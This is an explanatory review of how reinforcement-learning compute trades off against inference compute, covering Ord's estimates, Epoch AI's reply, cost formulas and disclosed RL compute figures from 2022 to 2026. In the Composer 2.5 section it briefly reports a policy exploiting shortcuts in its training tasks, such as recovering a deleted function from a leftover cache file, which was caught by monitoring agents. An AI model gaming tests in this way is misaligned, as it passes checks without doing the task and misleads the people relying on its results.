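*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) estimated the rate for language models from OpenAI's published charts. Two of these accompanied the launch of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and show accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. One plots accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis. The original compute axes had no numbers, but Ord's later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces a version with relative labels, which confirm that each axis covers a factor of about 100. A third chart, from the launch of o3, covers a wider range of RL training compute and uses a different version of AIME.

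| Chart | Increase in compute | Accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% → 80% | 30 |
| o1, RL | 100 times | 33% → 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000 times | 26% → 88% | 15.5 |

Going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times as much RL compute at the RL slope in the o1 chart, and about 7,400 times as much at the slope in the o3 chart. Ord rounds the ratio of the inference slope to the RL slope to 2, so 100 times as much inference compute matches 10,000 times as much RL compute, and about 3 times as much inference compute matches 10 times as much RL compute.

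Ord checks this rule against charts of accuracy by number of tokens. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on a coding benchmark and a science benchmark. But the GPT-5 comparison is weak support, because Ord infers that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3 partly from how well that figure would fit the pattern. The models may also differ in ways other than RL.

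The inference slope has broader support than the RL slope, which comes from one company's models and one type of mathematics test. For inference, Ord found a similar rise from 20% to 80% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME, and similar slopes for several OpenAI models on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-1. Some other combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

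Ord also compares RL with pretraining. Based on Jones and an Epoch AI study, he takes 100 times as much training to be worth roughly 1,000 times as much inference. Combined with his own rule, this implies that RL would have to grow a millionfold to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. The millionfold estimate is much less certain than the rule. At the rate Jones measured, 100 times as much training replaces only about 225 times as much inference, which would lower the estimate to about 50,000. Jones also measured that rate in Hex, where the training was RL rather than next-token prediction.

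### Why the RL slope might be shallow

RL rewards carry little information, but this alone does not explain a shallow slope. If every result took 10,000 times as much compute as it would with richer feedback, the line would shift to the right but stay equally steep. A commenter made this point in the LessWrong discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), and Ord agreed that the information argument could explain only part of his result.

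Growing answer length could explain more of it. As DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, the average answer grew roughly linearly from 500 to about 9,000 tokens over 8,000 steps. If answer length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps. A policy that improved with the logarithm of its steps would then gain half as much from a tenfold increase in compute as from a tenfold increase in steps.

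This would make the shallow slope partly a result of how developers run RL. Limiting answer length would reduce the compute each step needs, but it could stop the policy from learning to reason for longer. The same commenter guessed that RL compute would have to grow by the 1.5th power or the square of the pretraining factor, not the cube that Ord's estimate implies. Matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute, instead of a million times as much.

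### Longer reasoning and better answers

RL can raise a model's score by improving answers of a given length and by teaching the model to make good use of longer reasoning. Only the second increases the inference compute used per question.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord split Claude Sonnet 3.7's gain over its starting point into two parts. He assumed that the starting point was an October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different numbers of tokens. The distance from Sonnet 3.5's score up to that line, at the same number of tokens, is the gain from better answers. The rest of the gain comes from longer reasoning.

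| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the earlier model's answers. At the rate accuracy rises with length, the 6-point gain at the same length equals the gain from using about twice as much inference compute.

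Epoch AI's researchers had earlier attributed about half of the gain to each effect. They measured the first effect by turning off the reasoning model's thinking, but it still wrote about twice as much as the earlier model. Ord's method corrects for that difference, but his analysis covers only one pair of models, and the straight line must bend as scores approach 0% or 100%. This matters most for the mock AIME, where Ord also tried S-shaped curves and found that longer reasoning still accounted for most of the gain.

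The split also doesn't mean that the developer could have achieved 82% of the MATH gain without RL. The earlier model might have gained little from 30 times as many tokens because it had not learned to use them. In that case, nearly all of the gain required RL, and most of it also required more inference.

### When extra RL is cheaper

A poor exchange rate doesn't necessarily make RL a bad investment, because the developer pays for training once and for inference with every question. Let R be the amount already spent on RL, and let I be the amount the developer will spend on inference over the model's lifetime at the current answer length. Multiplying inference by k costs an extra (k − 1) × I. Matching that gain with RL, at Ord's rate, costs an extra (k² − 1) × R. RL is therefore cheaper when

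(k − 1) × I > (k² − 1) × R

Since k² − 1 equals (k − 1)(k + 1), this simplifies to

I > (k + 1) × R

To match a tenfold increase in inference, extra RL is cheaper if lifetime inference spending is more than 11 times the original RL spending. For other exponents, the threshold is (k^a − 1) / (k − 1):

| Increase in inference to match | a = 1 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1 | 2.1 | 4 |
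| 10 times | 1 | 3.4 | 11 |
| 100 times | 1 | 10 | 101 |

Suppose a developer has spent $10 million on RL and expects to spend $200 million on inference, 20 times as much. Achieving the gain from a tenfold increase in inference compute would cost an extra $1.8 billion through inference or $990 million through RL, so RL is cheaper. Achieving the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute would cost an extra $19.8 billion through inference or about $100 billion through RL.

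Scaling both RL and inference is much cheaper than scaling either alone. With 100 times as much RL and 10 times as much inference, the developer gets the same hundredfold gain for a total of $3 billion. At the cheapest combination, inference spending is always *a* times RL spending, or twice at Ord's rate. Ord suggested in the LessWrong discussion that RL should grow by one order of magnitude for every two orders of magnitude of inference. But if the total cost is the sum of the two, the one-to-two ratio applies to the amounts spent, and both should grow by the same factor.

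RL was a good deal at first because developers spent so little on it compared with inference. Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, while leading developers already spent more on running their models than on training them, so inference spending was at least 100 times RL spending. If RL grew to half of all training costs and inference cost as much as training, the ratio of inference to RL spending would be 2. At Ord's rate, any further increase in RL would then cost at least as much as the inference it replaced.

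The formula assumes that extra RL leaves answer length unchanged, which is doubtful if most of the gain comes from longer reasoning. If RL also makes answers m times as long, the condition becomes

(k − m) × I > (k² − 1) × R

For k = 10, tripling the answer length raises the threshold from 11 to about 14. If the answers become ten times as long, RL never uses less compute. Letting answers grow can still be worthwhile if it makes the model more capable, as when Khatri and colleagues raised the length limit, but it doesn't save inference compute.

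The formula also assumes that both lines stay straight, that there are enough good prompts for a run k² times as large, and that RL improves performance on the tasks people bring to the model. These assumptions favor RL. The formula counts extra inference on every question, although a developer could limit it to the hard ones. If hard questions account for only a tenth of inference spending, the threshold applies to that tenth.

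A developer also has to pay for RL before knowing how much the model will be used. With steady use, modest training costs soon become a small part of the total. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) makes this argument for translation models trained with RL, and therefore compares them by inference cost. Training the models to reason before translating improved quality only slightly and raised the training cost.

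### Epoch AI's reply

The research group Epoch AI accepts that when extra inference can solve a task at all, it often takes less compute than extra RL training. But its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that Ord's estimate relies on limited data. The slopes come from a few points on charts that omit most training details, and those details often change scaling trends.

RL methods have probably also improved since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient at first, when RL was a small part of its training costs. Epoch AI points to an experiment in which the ScaleRL recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, though with much less compute than OpenAI used. Doubling the RL slope would reduce a from 2 to 1, so that 100 times as much inference would be worth 100 times as much RL instead of 10,000. A method that reached every score with a tenth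 of the compute would save a lot of money but leave a unchanged, because it wouldn't make the line steeper.

Epoch AI's other main objection is that high inference costs don't last long. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached that score with 5 million. Because GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, the cost fell by a factor of only about three in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It cautions that benchmarks may overstate this trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and can be brittle on other tasks.

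Falling prices make heavy inference more affordable, but they don't directly change the exchange rate between RL compute and inference compute. An RL run consists largely of sampling answers, so cheaper tokens also make RL cheaper. Falling prices still favor inference somewhat in the break-even calculation, because the developer pays for RL now and for much of the inference later, at lower prices.

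The exchange rate does not apply to tasks that no amount of inference could solve before RL. Epoch AI cites many of the long software tasks that the evaluator METR uses as examples. If a model's chance of success is practically zero, using 100 or 1,000 times as many tokens will not help. A LessWrong commenter similarly argued that RL raises the level at which more inference stops helping. Ord replied that most of RL's benefit still comes from making longer reasoning useful, so the developer pays for inference as well. The two positions are compatible, but they imply that a single exchange rate applies only to tasks that the model can already sometimes solve.

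Ord's comments in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) have the same date as Epoch AI's reply and do not answer it directly. He expected appreciable slowing from 2027 onward rather than in 2026. He also warned that scores on benchmarks that ignore cost can keep rising because developers spend more on inference. He added that RL helps mainly on tasks with verifiable rewards, so benchmark scores may overstate progress on other tasks.

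On LessWrong, Ord had also doubted that customers would pay for much more inference. Many consumers pay about $1 a day, and he thought most would not accept more than about $10 a day anytime soon. A commenter replied that RL lets models do longer and more valuable tasks, for which people will pay much more. Ord found this more plausible for some business uses, such as coding.

### What 2026 adds

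Newer results show continued gains from RL but give no new estimate of the exchange rate. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-1.6, a coding model from the company Cognition. Cognition started from the same pretrained model as SWE-1.5 and expanded its systems to allow about 100 times as much RL compute. An early version of SWE-1.6 scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks.

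The new model also thought for longer and took more turns on hard problems, sometimes overthinking and checking its work excessively. The score therefore combines the effects of RL and extra inference. The researchers had also improved the RL method and added training environments, and the run was still in progress.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that performance on an internal coding benchmark continued to improve after Cursor increased RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model. Composer 1.5 also writes thinking tokens before it answers, and Cursor considers these critical to its intelligence. Estimating how much inference compute the extra RL replaced would require scores at several answer lengths for at least two checkpoints of the same RL run. If scores were plotted against answer length, the horizontal distance between the checkpoints' curves would give the estimate.

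Tests of weaker models with extra inference offer indirect evidence that inference often can't make up for training. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5, answering once, with cheaper models that used methods such as voting among several answers. Opus solved 148 of 160 workflow tasks and 13 of 30 tasks in a computer terminal. The best results from a cheaper model called Flash were 82 and 3.

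In mathematics, Flash came much closer, solving 52 of 60 problems to Opus's 57. But at peak prices it cost $0.176 per task, compared with $0.103 for Opus. At half price, Flash was cheaper than Opus but still less accurate. Flash needed no extra inference for coding, where it solved 99 of 100 problems with a single answer each, at about half the cost of Opus. The models differ in much more than RL, so these results cannot show how much inference compute would replace a given amount of RL training compute, but they suggest that the amount depends heavily on the task.

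### Selecting answers and training on them

The best evidence on learned rewards comes from Hou and colleagues. They found that best-of-N sampling improved average accuracy across four mathematics, science and programming benchmarks much more than PPO training with N samples per prompt did.

PPO with 4 or 16 samples per prompt raised the average from 45.6 to between 47.6 and 49.6, depending on the reward model and the number of samples. With best-of-N, choosing from more answers sometimes lowered scores in science and programming, probably because of errors in the reward model.

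RL can be seen as building this kind of selection into the policy. Suppose that a share u of the model's possible answers score lower than a particular answer. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability by

N × u^(N − 1)

Best-of-N sampling with N = 16 makes the best answers almost 16 times as likely and an average one about 2,000 times less likely. Ideal RL with a KL penalty has a similar effect, multiplying each answer's probability by an amount proportional to exp(reward / β). The KL divergence between best-of-N and the original model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only about 1.8 for N = 16. In principle, a policy with this much divergence could write answers as good as the best of 16 on its first attempt.

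In practice, some of the gain is lost because the reward model scores finished answers, while the policy has to write a good one without seeing the alternatives. Selection can reject an answer that contains an arithmetic slip, but training can only make such slips less common, and it has to do so for every question with one set of weights. What the policy learns from its training prompts may also not fully generalize to new ones.

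Not all of the difference that Hou and colleagues measured is a loss of this kind, because N has a different role in each method. A larger N makes selection stricter at inference, whereas in PPO it mainly makes each update more precise. How far the policy moves in PPO depends on the learning rate, the KL penalty and the number of steps, so a run with N = 16 is not designed to reproduce best-of-16.

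AlphaZero shows that the gains from selection can accumulate over many rounds of training. The search finds better moves than the network would have chosen, the network learns to predict them, and the next search starts from a stronger network. The rules of Hex provide an exact reward in every round, whereas repeated rounds of training on a fixed learned reward would eventually over-optimize it.

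Training can still be the better use of compute because best-of-N needs so much for every question. With a 9B policy and a 32B reward model, generating and scoring 16 answers takes about 73 times as much compute as generating one. If answers are 1,000 tokens long, the extra compute would exceed that of the whole 800,000-rollout RLHF run in the earlier example after about 95,000 questions, which a popular product could answer in minutes.

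### When sampling beats more training

In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) worked out when more sampling helps more than more training in a simplified mathematical setting. A model learns to predict numbers from n training examples, then samples k predictions for each new question. A judge scores the predictions by how close they are to its own estimate, which may be wrong. More training here means more supervised examples, not RL, so the results do not show how much inference compute could replace a given amount of RL compute.

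If the judge is perfect and always picks the highest-scoring prediction, the average squared error for large k is approximately

(π × s² / k²) × exp(Δ² / s²)

where s is the spread of the model's predictions and Δ is how far their average is from the truth. Doubling the number of samples cuts the error to a quarter. The exponential term grows quickly when the model is poor. If its average prediction is off by two standard deviations, it needs about seven times as many samples as an unbiased model to reach the same error.

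In this theory, drawing more samples reduces error more than adding training data when the judge is accurate, the selection is strict and the model already has plenty of data for a fairly easy task, because extra training examples then hardly help. The advantage of sampling shrinks as the task becomes harder. If the selection is loose, so that lower-scoring predictions are often chosen, more training data can help more than extra samples, even with a perfect judge.

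If the judge is inaccurate enough, the error first falls and then rises as the number of samples k grows, much like over-optimization in RL. Choosing among the samples less strictly can then help, because it reduces the influence of the judge's mistakes. Halder and Pehlevan had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer grade-school mathematics questions and a general 7B language model judge the answers, and found that accuracy peaked at a certain number of samples and a certain level of strictness. With a specialized reward model that checks each step of a solution, the error kept falling almost steadily with more samples, though at a different rate from the simple 1/k² law.

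## Growth of RL compute from 2023 to 2026

The cost of adding more RL depends on how much a developer already does, and few developers publish that. The table lists the main publicly available figures, starting with InstructGPT in 2022. "Disclosed" means the developer published the figure, "derived" means it follows arithmetically from published figures, and "estimated" means outsiders worked it out.

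| Date | Model | Compute | Relative to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT, 175B | RL: 60 petaflop/s-days | 1.6% of GPT-3's pretraining operations | Compute disclosed, share derived |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL: 101,000 H800 GPU-hours | 3.6% of the GPU-hours for training DeepSeek-V3 | Hours disclosed, share derived |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero | All post-training: 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 | 5.3% of the GPU-hours for training DeepSeek-V3 | Hours disclosed, share derived |
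| April 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | RL: 140,000 H100 GPU-hours, about 10^23 operations | Under 1% of the original base model's pretraining | Hours disclosed, the rest estimated |
| April 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | RL: under 10^20 operations | Under 0.01% of pretraining operations | Estimated |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | No absolute figure | 10 times o1's training compute | Disclosed, but outsiders inferred that it means RL |
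| July 2025 | Grok 4 | RL "at pretraining scale" | Over 10 times the compute of earlier RL | Disclosed |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | No absolute figure | All post-training: over 10% of pretraining cost | Disclosed |
| Early 2026 | Composer 1.5 | No absolute figure | RL: 20 times Composer 1's. All post-training: over 100% of the base model's pretraining compute | Disclosed |
| December 2026 | Most Claude models of 2026 | All training, including RL: under 10^26 operations | No share given | Disclosed |

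The ratio of post-training to pretraining compute climbs from under 2% to over 100%, but the rows come from different companies and count different things, so they don't give a growth rate. Only DeepSeek appears twice with a comparable ratio, which rose from about 5% for R1 to over 10% for V3.2 in eleven months. DeepSeek gives only a minimum for V3.2, so the increase could be much larger than twofold.

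The table has no entries for 2023 and 2024 because developers disclosed so little. OpenAI released o1 in 2024 without saying how much RL compute it had used.

### From InstructGPT to DeepSeek-R1

Ouyang and colleagues reported that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. To turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning of the 175B model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RL took 60. RL therefore used 1.6% of the total compute for the three stages.

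The 60 petaflop/s-days figure is for the version of InstructGPT that alternated RL updates with training on pretraining text, so RL alone took somewhat less. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on this kind of training was more cost-effective than building larger models.

In its R1-Zero experiment, DeepSeek applied RL with verifiable rewards directly to its V3 base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. V3's full training took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, according to the V3 paper as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), so R1-Zero used 3.6% as many. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% because they round R1-Zero's run to 100,000 GPU-hours and divide by V3's pretraining alone.

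The share of compute depends more on which models are counted than on rounding. DeepSeek started again from the V3 base to train R1, the version meant for general use, which took 41,000 GPU-hours, or 1.5% of V3's total. Adding R1-Zero and the 5,000 GPU-hours spent creating example answers for supervised fine-tuning raises the share to 5.3%. Neither figure includes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a 30B model on older chips.

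### Two tenfold jumps

OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* describes "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". The passage is about RL, but OpenAI doesn't say that the training figure covers RL alone. Epoch AI inferred that it does from a chart in OpenAI's launch presentation. The earliest o1 checkpoint on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME, the mathematics competition. It could hardly have scored that high if its compute figure had included pretraining. Khatri and colleagues describe the jump as "more than" tenfold, slightly stronger than OpenAI's wording.

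xAI made a similar announcement about Grok 4. It ran RL on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with over ten times as much compute as before, and expanded its checkable training data from mostly mathematics and code to many more domains. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported the increase as 10 times the RL compute of Grok 3.

"Pretraining scale" could mean that RL used as many operations as pretraining, as many GPU-hours, or only as large a cluster. xAI also says it made training six times as compute-efficient. If the tenfold figure included that improvement, hardware time grew by less than a factor of two. The wording suggests that it didn't, so the effective increase was probably closer to 60-fold.

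### When another company trained the base model

Composer 1.5, a coding model, has the highest ratio in the table. Cursor says that Composer 1.5's post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. Post-training can include more than RL, but if nearly all of it was RL, the 20-fold increase in RL compute from Composer 1 to Composer 1.5 implies that Composer 1's RL used over 5% as much compute as pretraining.

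Cursor doesn't name the base model or give its size, and the ratio of RL to pretraining compute means little without them. An RL run of 10^25 operations is ten times the pretraining compute of a model pretrained with 10^24 operations, but a tenth of the pretraining compute of one that used 10^26. A company can therefore report a very high ratio by doing a moderate amount of RL on a small base model.

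The ratio also depends on who paid for pretraining. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A developer that starts from an open model pays nothing for the original pretraining, so it has good reason to go well beyond the 20% to 28% RL share that worked best in the chess experiment. RL could account for most of the developer's own training spending even if it is a small part of the model's total training compute.

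Composer 2's training also doesn't divide cleanly into pretraining and post-training. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor first continued pretraining the Kimi model on a code-heavy data mix, then applied RL. Companies might count that extra pretraining as post-training because it came after the base model, or as pretraining because the method was the same.

Conversely, some models' low RL shares understate how much their abilities depend on RL. Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and fine-tuned it on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 before RL. Microsoft likewise fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on answers from OpenAI's o3-mini before RL. Epoch AI estimates that Phi-4-reasoning's own RL stage involved only about 46,000 answers. The compute totals for Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning don't include the RL that taught R1 and o3-mini to reason.

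### GPU-hours and operations

RL compute looks much larger when measured in GPU-hours than in operations. During RL, the model generates text one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory at each step, so the processors spend much of their time waiting. In pretraining, the model processes thousands of tokens at once, so they wait less.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's maximum speed. For RL, they give 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. If pretraining runs at 25% and RL at 5%, and a developer spends equal GPU-hours on each, RL accounts for 50% of the time but only 17% of the operations.

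The difference may have been even larger for R1-Zero. Its answers lengthened steadily during training and averaged about 4,750 tokens over 8,000 steps. If each step used 512 answers, as in a similar DeepSeek run with a 32B model, the policy would have generated about 19 billion tokens. V3 uses 37B parameters for each token. At 10 operations per parameter per token for sampling, reference scoring and training, the 8,000 steps would have taken about 7 × 10^21 operations.

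Even if R1-Zero's complete run took twice as many operations, that would be about 0.5% of the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations in V3's training, although the run used 3.6% as many GPU-hours. The chips would have run at about 4% of their arithmetic capacity. InstructGPT's RL took 5.2 × 10^21 operations, so R1-Zero, nearly three years later, may have used only one to three times as many. RL would have been a smaller share of pretraining operations for R1-Zero than for InstructGPT.

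Before DeepSeek published its costs, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI had made a much higher estimate for R1's RL of about 2 trillion tokens, 6 × 10^23 operations and $1 million, or about 20% of V3's pretraining. The 147,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek later reported could have supplied at most 5.2 × 10^23 operations, even with every chip running at its full 16-bit speed. Because this estimate missed by so much for one of the best-documented reasoning models, estimates for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models should have wide error margins.

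GPU-hours on different chips aren't equivalent either. Khatri and colleagues' longest run trained a policy of only 8B parameters and took about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero, but it used much faster GB200 chips.

### Experiments, failed runs and synthetic tasks

Nearly all the figures in the table cover only the training that went into a released model. To see how much that leaves out, Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with companies' total spending on compute for research and development. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

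| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. For every dollar spent on a final run, the companies spent roughly $3 to $9 on this other work. The shares are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run total is an estimate for one video model, and leaving out its video models lowers the company's final-run share to about 12%. Experiments also tend to use hardware less efficiently, so final runs probably make up a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

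None of the three companies says how much of the remainder was RL. RL's share could be large, since RL recipes are newer than pretraining recipes and fail more often. Khatri and colleagues' study took over 400,000 GPU-hours, and the longest run used only about a quarter of that. A developer that counted the whole project would report about four times as much RL compute as one that counted only the longest run, and both could call their figure the compute used for RL.

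The accounting conventions described earlier don't resolve this, since they let developers leave out reward model training or discarded versions. Comparing two figures from one developer is usually safer than comparing figures from different developers, provided the developer hasn't changed its method in between.

Creating the training tasks also takes compute. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model learned to solve most of its training problems during RL, so Cursor selected and generated harder ones as the run went on. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the original tests.

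The policy sometimes found shortcuts, and once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor used AI agents to catch such cases. A developer could count the compute for agents that create tasks and monitor answers as RL, data preparation or general research. That choice will affect the RL compute total more as tasks become harder to make and easier to exploit.

### Epoch AI's forecast

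In 2025, soon after o3's release, Epoch AI forecast that the tenfold jumps in RL compute could not last. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would match the compute of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

The forecast depends mostly on how far behind RL was at the start. RL would catch up in about 7 to 13 months if it started at a hundredth of the compute of the largest training runs, and in about 11 to 20 months if it started at a thousandth. Epoch AI thought the gap was probably less than a thousandfold, because the largest runs used more than 10^26 operations and it estimated that the RL for R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra used more than 10^23. The estimate for R1 was too high, so the gap may have been wider than it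 appeared.

Each tenfold jump also adds far more to the total than the one before:

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Increase in the combined total |
|---|---|
| 1% → 10% | 9% |
| 10% → 100% | 82% |
| 100% → 1,000% | 450% |

The first jump in RL compute adds almost nothing to the training budget, while the third requires a budget more than five times as large, so developers could make the early jumps with hardware they already had. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. He added that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions or billions.

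Epoch AI thought that progress in reasoning models might slow as growth in compute slowed. It also named other possible obstacles, including a shortage of suitable problems and poor transfer to tasks outside mathematics and code. But it acknowledged that better data and algorithms, rather than compute, might have produced most of the gains so far, in which case progress could continue.

### What happened next

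The first part of the forecast was right for two companies. xAI announced RL at pretraining scale within months, and Cursor's RL compute passed its base model's pretraining compute in early 2026. DeepSeek's was over 10% of pretraining compute in December 2025, so it may still have had room for another large jump. None of the three has since published a figure that would show whether RL growth then slowed to fourfold a year. Cursor is training its next model from scratch with ten times as much compute, but that figure covers all stages of training.

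Progress in AI capabilities had not slowed by the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. This doesn't show that RL compute was still growing tenfold every few months, since better methods could also have caused the acceleration.

Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 suggests that methods mattered a great deal. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), shows how its models' pretraining loss changed over time. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports, and some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in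 capabilities and says public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high.

The total includes post-training and RL, according to a clarification on X relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. RL for these models therefore also took less than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI had estimated that the largest training runs were above that level in early 2025, and at fourfold growth a year they would have exceeded 8 × 10^26 by late 2026. Most of Anthropic's models were far below the ceiling that the forecast assumed.

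That barely constrains the RL share. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 10^24 of RL would fit under the limit, as would one with 3 × 10^25 of pretraining and 6 × 10^25 of RL. The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same LessWrong thread, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too.

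The limit is also consistent with the spending Amodei predicted. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10^24 operations and cost about $6 million, so 10^26 operations at the same rate would cost $200 million. That training ran at about 30% of the chips' maximum speed. If RL runs at 5%, each operation costs six times as much, and $300 million spent on RL for one model buys only about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, well under the limit.

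Total spending has kept growing at about the rate Epoch AI expected for training. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You found that Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. A training run of 10^26 operations would cost 2% of Anthropic's spending in that quarter at V3's rate, or 12% if the whole run were RL at 5% of maximum speed. Anthropic's total also covers research and serving customers, so its growth is a poor guide to the growth of RL in any one model. The spending does show that hardware wasn't the only thing keeping most Claude models under 10^26 operations.

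### How much of the growth is RLHF

Most of the growth in these figures comes from RL on tasks with checkable answers. R1-Zero used verifiable rewards, xAI expanded its verifiable data, and Cursor's synthetic tasks come with tests. InstructGPT, from 2022, is the only entry in the table whose RL relied on human preferences alone.

Later models still go through RLHF, but developers don't report its compute separately. Kaplan describes a single RL stage that teaches Claude to solve science problems and write code, and to be helpful, honest and harmless. The total compute for such a stage could grow a hundredfold while the part used for training on preferences stayed the same.

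The preference part of RL compute probably grew more slowly. Chat replies are usually much shorter than chains of reasoning, so each rollout takes less compute. Over-optimization also limits how long a run with a fixed reward model can usefully last. When DeepSeek trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. A developer that sees this has more reason to stop the run or improve the reward model than to train for ten times as long.

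Even with an unchanged recipe, RLHF compute would have grown with model size, because a larger policy needs more operations per token. Its share of training compute could still have fallen. GPT-3 was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, very few for a model of its size by current standards. If OpenAI had pretrained the same model on 15 trillion tokens and then repeated InstructGPT's RL exactly, the RL would have used about 0.03% as much compute as pretraining, instead of 1.6%. Keeping the 2022 ratio would have required 50 times as much RL compute.
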